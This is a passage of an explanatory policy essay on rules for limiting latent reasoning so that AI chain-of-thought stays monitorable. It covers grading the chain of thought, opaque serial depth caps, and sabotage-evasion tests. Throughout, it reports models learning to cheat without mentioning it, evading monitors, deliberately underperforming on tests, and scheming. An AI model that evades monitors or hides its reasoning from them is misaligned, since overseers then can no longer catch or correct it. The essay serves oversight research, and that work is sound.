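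The sceptic's other demand, that a rule should solve the problem, is harder to meet. Models can already do a lot of reasoning without writing it down, and the sceptic expects them to get better at this as developers scale them up and try to make them use fewer tokens, even if developers put no pressure on what the text says.

Later evidence supports this. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) found that models with lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) after their initial training were consistently better at reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports the same relationship, and also finds that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. Developers aim for lower perplexity whenever they train a better model,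 with or without recurrence, so monitorability could decline even if every developer complied with a limit on architecture.

### Training pressure on the chain of thought

A ban on any training that makes written reasoning less readable would be far too broad. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, which today's reasoning models depend on, and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Developers would also often discover a breach of the ban only after training had finished.

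A more workable rule would forbid developers to grade the chain of thought. OpenAI already aims not to do this during reinforcement learning, but it has done so by accident. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, though not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but accepted that there could be effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy because it expects that enough of this grading would eventually do damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A strict ban would have put all the affected models in breach. A drafter therefore has to decide what happens after an accident. If the model had to be withdrawn automatically, the company would have a strong reason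 not to look for accidents.

Some rewards damage monitorability much more than others. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for predicting which ones do. It divides a model's total reward into one part that depends only on the final output and another that depends only on the text of the chain of thought. Under this framework, the damage depends on whether text that scores well can still describe the computation the model needs for a good output.

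Suppose a coding model is rewarded for passing tests but loses reward if a monitor sees it planning to cheat. If cheating is the best way to pass, describing the plan honestly lowers the model's reward, so the two rewards are in conflict. In earlier experiments, models trained this way learned to cheat without mentioning it. If the developer instead rewards the model for writing its reasoning in capital letters, the model can still describe its plan to cheat, so the framework calls these rewards orthogonal and predicts no harm to monitorability. Rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring text also leads the model towards a better output, for example when a grader rewards sound steps in a proof. The framework predicts that aligned rewards will improve monitorability.

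The researchers tested their predictions in two settings. In one, models could plant a hidden weakness in code, and in the other they had to track a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to learn from, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no damage.

The coin-flip task shows why a ban on grading content would be too narrow. A length penalty doesn't depend on the text's content, but it pushed the model into abbreviations that a monitor could no longer interpret with confidence. Because the model needed to keep a record of the flips, shortening the text made it harder to read. The same penalty might do no harm on a task where the model was only padding its answer. Developers can also train a model to do the work of several written steps in one forward pass.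 Redwood Research does not count this as extra depth because the model itself is no deeper, so an architectural limit would permit it even though it leaves less text to read.

Training can also influence the style of a model's reasoning. Penalising a model for switching between languages, for example, makes its chain of thought easier to follow. Redwood Research does not treat this as making the text unreadable either, but it advises companies to be careful with any training on the chain of thought and to consider avoiding it. Training that grades only final answers can also affect the reasoning, and a ban on grading the chain of thought would not cover it.

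The framework would be a better basis for guidance than for a legal test. It assumes that the text is a fair account of the reasoning at the start of training, and it was tested in settings where the computations each task required were known. Frontier developers train on many kinds of tasks, and the same reward may be harmless on one and damaging on another. Developers would also classify their own rewards.

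A flat ban on grading the chain of thought would also rule out some training that seems to help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It increases the mutual information between the two, which is how much reading one reduces uncertainty about the other. It does not use a monitor or labelled examples of misbehaviour, so the model gains nothing by learning to fool a particular monitor. The training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had made harder to monitor, by compressing it, by training against a monitor or by training on synthetic documents. On models with undamaged reasoning, it also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses.

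This is a good reason to write the prohibition more narrowly, but it does not show that the method would expose a model's motives, since text can predict an answer very well and still leave out why the model chose it. A narrower rule could forbid any reward that depends on whether a monitor finds signs of misbehaviour in the chain of thought. That would cover the most dangerous known case while allowing Bakker and Anwar's method and harmless rules about formatting. It would not cover penalties on length, which developers have an obvious reason to use because shorter reasoning costs less to run.

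## Measuring how much a model can compute before it writes

A cap on depth needs a precise measure of depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that a model can do without passing through a step people can interpret. This avoids the vagueness of counting layers. Engineers could disagree about whether a step that only rescales some numbers is a separate layer, and one attention layer involves more sequential steps than a simple linear layer.

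### The definition

The measure treats a model as a circuit made of very simple operations, called gates. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, a gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest:

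depth of a model = minimum, over all permitted circuits that compute the same function, of the longest path in the circuit

"Permitted" refers to the circuit's size. Without a size limit, a giant table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for any model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the number of gates to grow only polynomially with the number of parameters.

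Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, even if other steps run at the same time. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two steps, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n, rounded up. The necessity argument for monitoring relies on a limit to depth, and complexity theorists have reason to think that this limit matters. If some widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain problems that ordinary computers solve in reasonable time, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. But these results concern how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so a regulator can't use them to work out how deep a model must be to plan a particular act of sabotage.

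To find the opaque serial depth, researchers mark the points in the circuit that people can read and measure only the stretches between them. If every token in a chain of thought is readable, an answer of 10,000 tokens has the same opaque serial depth as a single forward pass. The depth of each pass adds to the total when the tokens are not readable.

### Calculating it

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

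- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and applies a function to the result (one step), which makes 2.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (one step), adds the results (two steps) and applies a function (one step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (one step) and adds the results (two steps), which makes 3.

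The total is 9. For a real model, finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so researchers build a reasonable one and report its depth as an upper bound. The table gives the bounds for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, calculated by hand and by a program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published.

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
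| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program takes seconds where a person needs hours, but it misses some shortcuts and gives figures about 28% higher. Depth increases only slightly with the length of the text. For the smallest model, the formula is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so going from 1,000 tokens to the maximum of 32,768 raises the depth from about 4,450 to 4,490.

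The program also gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 11 billion parameters per token, far below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower. Part of the gap is because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and Gemma had 48.

Redwood Research revised the definition in September 2026, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the newest version. They let a gate be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and they limit the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. More powerful gates can do several small operations at once, so the same model comes out shallower. In Gemma 3 1B, 22 layers look only at nearby text and take 73 steps each, four look at the whole text and take 79 each, and choosing the next token takes 32:

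22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

The depth of one small model is therefore 1,954, 4,490 or 5,728, depending on the method. A cap stated as a single number would be useless, because a developer could cut its model's reported depth by almost two-thirds just by switching methods. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated with the same method and the same effort. Equal effort matters because the figures are upper bounds, so a careless calculation for the reference model would overstate its depth and make the cap too loose. OpenAI's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 has the recommended form, but GPT-4's architecture is not public.

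For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give a rule of thumb:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the internal vectors and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and a million tokens of text has a depth of about 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the length of the vectors adds only 400 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. The number of layers is therefore a fair shorthand for depth when comparing ordinary transformers. Redwood Research found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000 and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

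### What a cap would allow

Suppose a regulator measures computation in layers, takes an ordinary 100-layer model as the reference and sets the cap at twice its depth, or 200 layers.

| Design | Calculation | Depth | Under a cap of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with 100 layers | 100 | 100 | Allowed |
| Middle 40 layers run three times | 30 + 3 × 40 + 30 | 180 | Allowed |
| All 100 layers run twice | 2 × 100 | 200 | Allowed |
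| Middle 40 layers run four times | 30 + 4 × 40 + 30 | 220 | Banned |
| Ordinary model with 250 layers | 250 | 250 | Banned |
| 50 continuous thoughts through all 100 layers | 50 × 100 | 5,000 | Banned |

The last row counts one full pass for each continuous thought, as Sheffield and colleagues do. The pass that turns the final thought into a word would add another 100. A cap of 200 would allow one continuous thought if that pass counts, or two if it doesn't, which would rule out Coconut-style reasoning of any useful length. It would still allow the form of looping with the strongest evidence, in which a model runs the middle half of its layers twice and reaches a depth of 150.

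The exact cap matters much more for looped models than for continuous thoughts. A cap of 500 would also rule out the model with 50 continuous thoughts, but it would let a developer run the middle 40 layers in a looped model 11 times.

Ordinary models would eventually reach a fixed cap, though slowly. In open-weight models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. Redwood Research estimates that if training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow about 22% a year and double every three to four years. A cap at twice the depth of today's models would therefore not affect ordinary designs for a few years. Updating the reference model would avoid the problem, but the permitted amount of hidden computation would then keep rising.

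A single cap for all models would restrict small models less than large ones. If the cap were 34,000, twice the highest figure for open-weight models, Gemma 3 1B could run 17 continuous thoughts in a row under it (17 × 1,954 = 33,218). That may be acceptable if the aim is to restrain only the most capable models. To exclude latent reasoning in small models too, a drafter would have to limit the number of unreadable passes as well as the total depth.

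Computation is harder to cap in a model with long-term memory. If a model can read stored internal states, process them further and write the results back, each memory can build on the last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that no combination of layers, vector length and text length then limits the depth of the computation. A regulator could count how often the model writes to its memory, but the researchers expect the resulting bound to be too high to give any assurance.

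### How the choice of readable steps affects the result

The choice of gates changed the result for Gemma by a factor of up to three, but deciding which steps are readable can change a result a thousandfold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this decision to whoever applies the measure and suggest two ways of making it. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a step. The other is to look at what training rewarded, since a step trained to imitate human writing is likely to keep its human meaning. Redwood Research's conditions for readable text, described in the previous section, are a more specific version of the second approach. They are also fairly permissive, since under them ordinary reinforcement learning never makes a step unreadable, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues think enough of it might do so.

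The two groups disagree about models that feed back a weighted mixture of several possible next tokens instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixture as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens, and they cite evidence that only a few of the possible continuations matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such mixtures don't appear in the human text the model learned from. If a 100-layer model produces 1,000 of these mixtures, its depth is 100 layers if they count as readable and 100,000 if they don't.

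Even a step that everyone agrees is readable may show little of the model's reasoning. A diffusion model might change its draft from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", and a reader would see the change but not the reason for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't distinguish between reading a result and following the reasoning behind it.

### Whether a looped layer is worth a new one

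The cap counts a repeated layer the same as a new one. Scott Alexander defends this in Astral Codex Ten by arguing that looping is no worse for oversight than building a deeper model, because oversight depends on how much processing happens before the model has to write something down. He also says that a repeated layer improves a model less than a new one does. A new layer adds its own weights, which give the model room for more knowledge and more ways of thinking, while a repeated layer reuses existing weights. He compares repeating a layer to giving a mathematician more time instead of giving the problem to a better mathematician.

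Alexander asked an AI model how much each change would improve a model, measured in generations such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It estimated 0.03 of a generation for doubling the layers by looping and about 0.25 for doubling them with new ones. This is very weak evidence, but Schwethelm and colleagues also found, in the experiments described earlier, that looping helps less than adding new layers. They estimate that three passes through a block are worth about 1.7 separate blocks, so the looped model with a depth of 180 would predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 60 + 1.66 × 40 ≈ 126 layers.

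Giving repeated layers less weight on these grounds would be risky, because looping improves reasoning more than it improves stored knowledge, and a hidden plan depends mainly on reasoning. Counting every pass in full is more cautious.

Alexander also explains that developers don't loop a million times because each loop uses computing power that could have gone to writing more tokens. For any given amount of computing power, there is a best balance between computing longer on each token and producing more tokens. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep the number of loops low, but better training methods could shift the balance.

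His argument compares models of equal depth, but looping makes great depth easier to reach. A developer who wants an ordinary model with 1,000 layers has to store and train all of them. A looped model can reach the same depth by running 100 layers ten times, and some designs let the operator raise the number of loops after training. Sheffield and colleagues similarly argue that even if a looped model is no deeper than existing ones, developers could scale the same design much further. They note that even doubling depth through loops equals years of ordinary growth in depth.

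The equivalence fails completely in one version of looping. In a standard looped model, each pass over a new token reads the stored states from the same pass over earlier tokens, so information never returns to an earlier pass. Geiping and colleagues also described a version that saves memory by having different passes share the same storage. The first pass over a new token can then read what the last pass computed for the previous token. In the example with three passes through 40 layers, a result can move from the first pass to the third, return to the first pass at the next token and repeat the process, adding about 80 layers each time. After 1,000 tokens, the hidden chain could be around 80,000 layers long, even if the tokens themselves were meaningless filler.

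Sheffield and colleagues confirm that depth in this version grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A cap on loops per token would miss this growth, as would a cap on depth that a developer checked one token at a time. The cap has to apply to the whole answer, and an inspector has to know how the model stores its internal states.

### Shared states that add little depth

Agents that share stored states can also communicate without text while barely raising the measured depth. When one agent reads another's cache, each layer normally uses what the same layer stored for the other agent, so information still moves only upwards through the layers. The result resembles one model reading a very long text. If 1,000 agents like the 100-layer model above pooled their caches, S in the rule of thumb would be 1,000 times larger, but its logarithm would rise by only 10, increasing the depth by 11%,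 from 9,300 to 10,300.

That small increase does not reflect how much less an overseer can see. A cache can contain conclusions that an agent reached but never wrote, and 1,000 agents could now combine such conclusions without exchanging a message. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to report separately whether their agents share caches or store common memories as internal states.

Redwood Research also suggests measuring the total computation in any group of models connected by something other than readable text. Connecting the 1,000 agents would raise this total up to a thousandfold. But the total also rises whenever developers build larger models, so it grows much faster than depth as AI progresses normally. It would help a regulator notice a sudden jump, but it would make a poor fixed limit.

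### What a model could do and what it does

A model's depth limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence unseen, but doesn't show whether the model has learned to use those steps for planning or anything else an overseer would care about. A deep model may use its extra layers to choose better words and still write out its plans. A model can also become better at unwritten reasoning through ordinary training while its depth stays the same.

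A high depth figure can be misleading, as the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows. Each of its layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers, and each run adds 100 to the depth. The procedure has no learned parameters and so can't plan anything, yet the model's longest path would be 25% shorter without it. Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in its definition. A developer could easily justify an exception, and a better measure might give less weight to steps that compute very little. Kimi-K3, whose extra depth comes from an unusual attention mechanism, is less clear-cut, but Redwood Research thinks it is probably less of a concern than a model that reached the same depth by stacking layers.

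A low figure can also mislead if the model was trained on the outputs of a deeper one. Training one model on another's outputs is common and is called distillation. Sheffield and colleagues warn that it might teach a shallow model skills it could not have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. They suggest that companies disclose when they distil from a deep model. Without such a rule, a company could comply with a cap on the models it releases and still pass on to them some of what a much deeper model had learned.

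### Ability without a chain of thought

Researchers can measure unwritten reasoning more directly by having a model answer problems immediately, without a chain of thought. Redwood Research proposes using this measure in addition to depth or instead of it. Better models tend to improve both with and without a chain of thought, so a high score alone would not show that a new design had made the model more opaque. The proposal therefore compares the two improvements using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

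Suppose, with invented numbers, that past models gained two points without a chain of thought for every three points they gained overall. A developer changes its training data, and the new model gains six points overall and four without a chain of thought, which matches the trend. The developer then tries a looped design, which also gains six points overall but nine without a chain of thought. The five points above the trend suggest that the design has moved reasoning out of the text.

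This test can reveal changes that a measure of depth would not show, such as training that teaches a model to do several steps in one pass. It also lets a company keep more of its architecture secret. Redwood Research says the problems would ideally focus on the most worrying abilities, such as getting around safeguards or communicating with other agents through internal states.

A fair score is hard to get because a model told to answer immediately may score below its ability, perhaps deliberately. Further training on similar problems can bring out its full ability, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that too much may teach it new abilities. For a very different architecture, researchers may not agree on what kind of further training is fair. A model must also be trained before it can be scored, so the score comes too late to help decide whether to train it, whereas an engineer can calculate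 depth from the design alone. A developer could get an early indication by first testing a small model of the same design, if the effect carries over to larger ones.

Comparing models with the trend also doesn't show whether the trend itself is safe. If every new model gains four points without a chain of thought for every six overall, none will stand out, but each will be able to do more without writing out its reasoning. Eventually, a model exactly on trend might be able to work out a harmful plan unseen. A rule based on this measure would therefore need an absolute limit on ability without a chain of thought, as well as a limit on disproportionate increases. Nobody has yet established where the absolute limit should be.

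## Judging a model by test results instead of its design

An outcome-based limit lets developers use any design, as long as a monitor can still catch the finished model misbehaving in tests. Caps on depth and bans on continuous thoughts instead restrict the design itself, because some designs might make models harder to oversee.

### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, proposed a limit of this kind in the 2026 post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Developers write risk reports to explain why their models are safe enough to use, and Hubinger thinks these reports depend most on the argument that models cannot yet commit sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. Such sabotage is hard enough to require written reasoning, and models are still bad at controlling what they write. He thinks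 latent reasoning and training against the chain of thought are harmful almost entirely because they could help a model hide sabotage, so he wants companies to test for that.

Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it fails the following kind of test:

1. The model gets an ordinary main task and a difficult side task that amounts to sabotage.
2. The developer pushes the model to complete the side task without detection.
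3. A monitor about as capable as the model looks for anything suspicious, using whatever interpretability tools the developer uses in practice.

The test measures whether the model could fool the monitor if it tried, but not whether it would try. Hubinger would start with something weaker than a full ban, such as a joint statement by the companies or a transparency requirement.

Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on AI systems that deceive their developers, recommend a similar rule for both internal and public use. They say internal use matters because companies use current models to design and evaluate the next ones, so a deceptive model could distort a developer's understanding of several generations. Their rule blocks a model only if it can evade its safeguards and could plausibly cause severe harm, so it does not block weak models. The paper draws on a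 workshop in Shanghai, and many of its authors work at Chinese universities and companies, so the idea has support beyond the American companies Hubinger was addressing.

### Why both sides might accept it

People who want to ban latent reasoning expect it to make monitoring much less effective, which would cause models that use it to fail the test. Sceptics expect these models to pass, because they think interpretability tools will make up for the missing text or that some training on the chain of thought would lead models to explain themselves more fully. Hubinger argues that both groups should accept the same rule, since each expects the evidence to support its view.

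Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model, so a company whose model failed could change either to get it approved. It could improve the monitor, for example with better interpretability tools, or undo whatever made the model less informative, such as a latent-reasoning design or a reward that penalised honest reasoning.

The rule would also apply to ordinary transformers, which a ban on recurrence would not cover. If their written reasoning stopped being useful, companies would have to stop building larger versions until their other tools caught up.

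### What a pass would have to mean

Hubinger gives no pass mark, and Duan and colleagues decline to set one because the right figure depends on the test and the safeguards. A regulator would have to choose one. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If a monitor catches all n attempts, and the attempts are independent, the highest evasion rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

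(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3 ÷ n

After 300 attempts without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a miss, and they have to be varied, because repeating a few tasks gives little evidence about others.

The rule also has to limit false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything would let any model pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its staff can investigate 500 alarms, so its monitor can flag only 0.05% of sessions. If the company tests the monitor at a more sensitive setting that flags 1%, it is testing a setting it could not use, because staff would face 10,000 alarms a day.

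"Serious sabotage" also needs a definition. In an earlier post, *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, Hubinger was concerned with abilities well beyond those in a published set of sabotage tests, and thought that even a model with perfect scores would probably fall short of what he had in mind. If the tasks are too easy, the rule will block models that could not do much damage. But a model may fail tasks that are too hard because it can't do the sabotage at all, and then the test will not measure the monitor.

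One reader of Hubinger's proposal questioned its starting point, asking how anyone could still rely on the argument in the risk reports after companies' monitoring had failed to catch several serious incidents. The reader thought these failures had more to do with the companies' competence. A sabotage test would not reveal that kind of failure, because it only measures how well a monitor works when it is running. So the rule would have to require companies to run the tested monitor on all the work it is supposed to protect.

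### How hard to push the model

Developers call this kind of pushing "elicitation", and Hubinger considers it probably the trickiest part of his proposal. The test result can depend more on how hard the developer pushes than on the model's design. The evasion rates in this table are invented, and the pass mark is 5%.

| Strength of the push | Ordinary model | Latent-reasoning model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
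| A simple instruction | 0% | 1% | Both pass |
| A carefully improved instruction | 1% | 3% | Both pass |
| Some training on the task | 3% | 15% | Only the ordinary model passes |
| Heavy training on the task | 70% | 75% | Both fail |

If testers don't push a model hard enough to evade the monitor, it can pass the test even though it is capable of evasion. The model may also hide its ability on purpose. Duan and colleagues cite a study in which frontier models that knew about the monitoring deliberately underperformed without detection 16% to 36% of the time. A test that relies on instructions alone is therefore least reliable for the models that are best at deception. Training helps because rewarding the model for succeeding makes it harder for the model to hold back.

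The test also becomes useless if it involves too much training against a monitor, since this may teach evasion to a model that would never otherwise have learned it. If every capable model fails, the test no longer distinguishes between designs, and companies have little reason to accept it. The developer has also produced a model trained to avoid detection, which it must keep securely isolated.

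Hubinger suggested starting with training on the sabotage tasks themselves, because he expected models to fail even then. In the long run, he considers training directly against the monitor too strong. He would have the test put about as much pressure on the chain of thought as the model's normal training realistically does.

This is a sensible principle, but it requires developers to know how much pressure they have applied. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for not knowing this. OpenAI has also graded chains of thought by accident. A company that didn't notice such a mistake would make its test too easy, and a company that did notice would have an incentive to hide it, because disclosing it would make the test harder. Indirect pressure from training on final answers is even harder to estimate.

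Redwood Research's sketch of a stress test, published in September 2026, uses the four levels in the table and reports the range of results instead of choosing a single strength. Redwood thinks some training is necessary to guard against deliberate underperformance, but heavy training may not be. The range is useful, but a pass-or-fail rule still needs to specify which level decides the result. The third level is the most defensible choice because it deals with underperformance without giving the model much opportunity to learn new skills. People could still dispute how much training counts as "some".

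Hubinger's expectation that models would fail to evade monitoring already looks less secure than when he wrote it. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card on two kinds of test, one that leaves the model's behaviour alone and one that gives it an incentive to evade monitoring. In tests of the second kind, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when given only an instruction to do so, which is the weakest push in the table. But these tests covered more than serious sabotage, so they don't show that Astra would fail Hubinger's test.

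### Judging a model after the money is spent

A commenter on Hubinger's post makes the case for a design-based commitment. They tentatively prefer Hubinger's rule to no commitment and like that it lets companies use any tools to pass, but doubt it would work while companies compete to release better models.

The main worry is that the results come only after a company's staff have put a great deal of work into a model that they have several strong reasons to ship. The results will also be open to interpretation, because people inside the company can argue about whether the push was fair or whether the test resembled the work the model will do. They will have this argument again with every new model, and the commenter expects that pressure to use the model will bias the decision each time.

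Both of Hubinger's ways to unblock a model have the same weakness. If the company improves its monitor, someone again has to decide whether the improvement is sufficient while a finished model is on hold. Undoing a design or a reward can mean repeating the training run, which the commenter calls incredibly expensive. A company would more likely try a cheap repair, such as a little extra training to make the reasoning readable again, and then argue that the repair had worked.

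Such a repair might help. Bakker and Anwar's extra training made unsafe responses easier to predict, from both the reasoning and the internal states, on all three sets of safety questions, but they trained a separate version of the model for each set. Predicting an unsafe response is also very different from catching deliberate sabotage. A company could cite results like these in good faith and still have a model that would evade its monitor.

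Hubinger replies that it is easier to get a new latent-reasoning design removed from the next training run when there is clear proof that it harms monitoring than when there is only suspicion. This partly answers the point about cost, because the company would be changing a model it hasn't trained yet.

The commenter agrees that evidence would help but doubts that it would arrive in time. The first model with a new design might look no worse than its predecessor, if the design only makes unwritten reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next. Suppose the longest task a model can do without writing anything down is 10 steps for both designs at first. It then grows by 2 steps per generation with the old design and by 5 with the new one:

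| Generation | Old design | New design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Third | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Fourth | 16 | 25 | 9 |

If the measurement can be off by 5 steps, nobody can be confident of a difference until the third generation, when the company may depend too heavily on the design to abandon it. The commenter therefore favors agreeing on a limit before companies have invested much in such designs.

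Hubinger's argument is convincing for a design that does obvious damage in its first model, and Coconut-style reasoning at scale might well do that. Modest looping is more likely to have the gradual effect the commenter describes. Nobody has published measurements over several generations of large looped models, so the disagreement is about which kind of harm to expect. A company could reduce the delay by testing prototypes, and Redwood Research points out that a design that is hard to monitor is easier to drop early in its development.

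### Misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for

The commenter's second objection is that sabotage tests cover only a few known kinds of behaviour. People who read a chain of thought can notice things they weren't looking for, such as faulty tests. A latent-reasoning model could do well on every sabotage test even though its developer could no longer notice such things. The score would then overstate how well the developer understood the model.

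The commenter also mentions an argument that latent reasoning makes scheming more likely, meaning that a model would pursue aims of its own while pretending to cooperate. Hubinger's test already assumes that the model wants to evade the monitor, so it may seem unaffected. But the risk in practice depends on how often models try as well as on how often they succeed:

undetected sabotage = number of attempts × share of attempts that the monitor misses

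If the monitor misses 1% of sabotage attempts under each of two designs, both designs get the same test result. But if one design leads to ten times as many attempts, it also leads to ten times as much undetected sabotage. There is little evidence about whether latent reasoning leads to more attempts.

Redwood Research suggests two further kinds of test besides planned sabotage tasks. Researchers could collect misbehaviour from a model's real work and check how much of the decision and the planning it wrote down, focusing on the largest steps missing from the text. They could also check whether a weaker, trusted monitor would have noticed the misbehaviour. A harder version trains the model to conceal some kinds of misbehaviour and checks whether other kinds then go undetected.

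The second kind is an auditing game, in which researchers deliberately give a model a flaw and auditors try to explain it. A full explanation covers what the model does wrong, what motivates it, what triggers it and what kind of training caused it. This comes closer to measuring whether people understand a model. Redwood Research admits that a realistic flaw whose correct explanation the researchers already know may be hard to create. The AI auditor's low success rate in Anthropic's auditing game also suggests that good scores will take a long time to achieve.

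These tests make poor pass-or-fail rules for now. The commenter thinks developers don't know how to push a model properly in them, and that the methods are so new that a company wanting a favourable result could distort them. They want companies to publish the results instead, with an outside party checking the methods. A company could then report a poor score and still use its model, so it would have less reason to distort the test.

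### Comparing the limits

| | Design-based limit | Outcome-based limit | Both requirements together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Clear for long chains of continuous thoughts, less so near a cap. Engineers can check before training. | Unclear until someone fixes the tasks, the push, the alarm rate and the pass mark. | The design part is clear, but the test still needs the same decisions. |
| Room for better tools | None, unless the rule includes exemptions or a review. | A better monitor can clear a blocked model. | Better tools help only models with permitted designs. |
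| Resistance to pressure | Stronger, because the decision comes before most of the spending. | Weaker, because a finished model is waiting. | Stronger for banned designs, weaker for the rest. |
| Failures missed | Ordinary models that get better at unwritten reasoning or at hiding their plans. | Behaviour outside the tests, and harm that develops slowly. | Behaviour outside the tests in permitted designs. |

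Design-based limits are also open to pressure, since companies can lobby for a higher cap or a generous definition of readable text. But they would be arguing about a general rule, with less money already committed to a particular model. Outcome-based limits are also hard to apply to models with published weights. Duan and colleagues note that their rule assumes someone is monitoring the model, which is hard to enforce once anyone can run a copy. Publishing detailed test methods lets outsiders check them but may help future models learn to evade the tests.

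The commenter asked Hubinger whether a commitment could include both a ban on the most opaque designs and the sabotage test. The ban would settle the highest-stakes disputes in advance and give interpretability researchers more time. The test would apply to every model still allowed, and it is needed even under a strict ban because ordinary transformers are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. The drawback is that a latent-reasoning model would stay banned even if tools became good enough to read it.

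One way to fix this is to ban the suspect designs by default and let a company earn an exemption. Redwood Research wants each company to state publicly which test results would convince it that such a design does not reduce monitorability. A rule could require the company to do so before training begins, and have an outside body judge the results. This would prevent the company from setting the pass mark after the model was finished. The company would still have to train a model of the banned kind to get the results, so the exemption would have to cover only small prototypes at first, and larger ones only as the evidence improved.

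## Whether a limit should reach research or only training and use

A new design usually starts as an idea in a paper. Researchers try it on a small model, a company scales up the versions that look promising, and one may end up in a frontier model that the company uses or sells. A limit on latent reasoning could apply at any of these stages. A limit that applies earlier affects more people and has to be based on less evidence about the design.

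| Where the limit applies | What it would stop | Who would be affected | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing ideas | Papers, talks, courses and shared code | Academics, students and company researchers, and their readers | Secret work inside companies, and everything already published |
| Small experiments | Training or converting small models | Universities, hobbyists and interpretability researchers | Private work on ordinary hardware |
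| Scaled-up prototypes | Large trial models that help a company decide whether to adopt a design | Research teams at well-funded developers | Small experiments, and designs that skip this step |
| Frontier training runs | A company's main training run with the design | The few companies that train such models | Prototypes just below the line, and latent reasoning added after training |
| Use inside or outside the company | Running the finished model | The company's staff and customers | The model itself, which someone could steal or run in secret |

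Some current proposals for general limits on AI would take effect at training or use. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists. Small experiments would fall below that threshold.

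### The case for acting early

Redwood Research proposes that companies' disclosures cover internal prototypes once they have been scaled up close to the frontier, partly because stopping a prototype wastes much less work than abandoning a finished frontier model. It also wants companies to reveal roughly what share of their research computing power, and how many researchers, they devote to designs that could allow much more latent reasoning. Those figures would let outsiders see a company becoming committed to a design before any product depends on it.

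Commitment matters because the harm may appear only over several generations, as in the previous section's example. The table shows the gaps from that example and an invented cost of going back to the old design. The cost rises as the company builds software, data and products around the new design.

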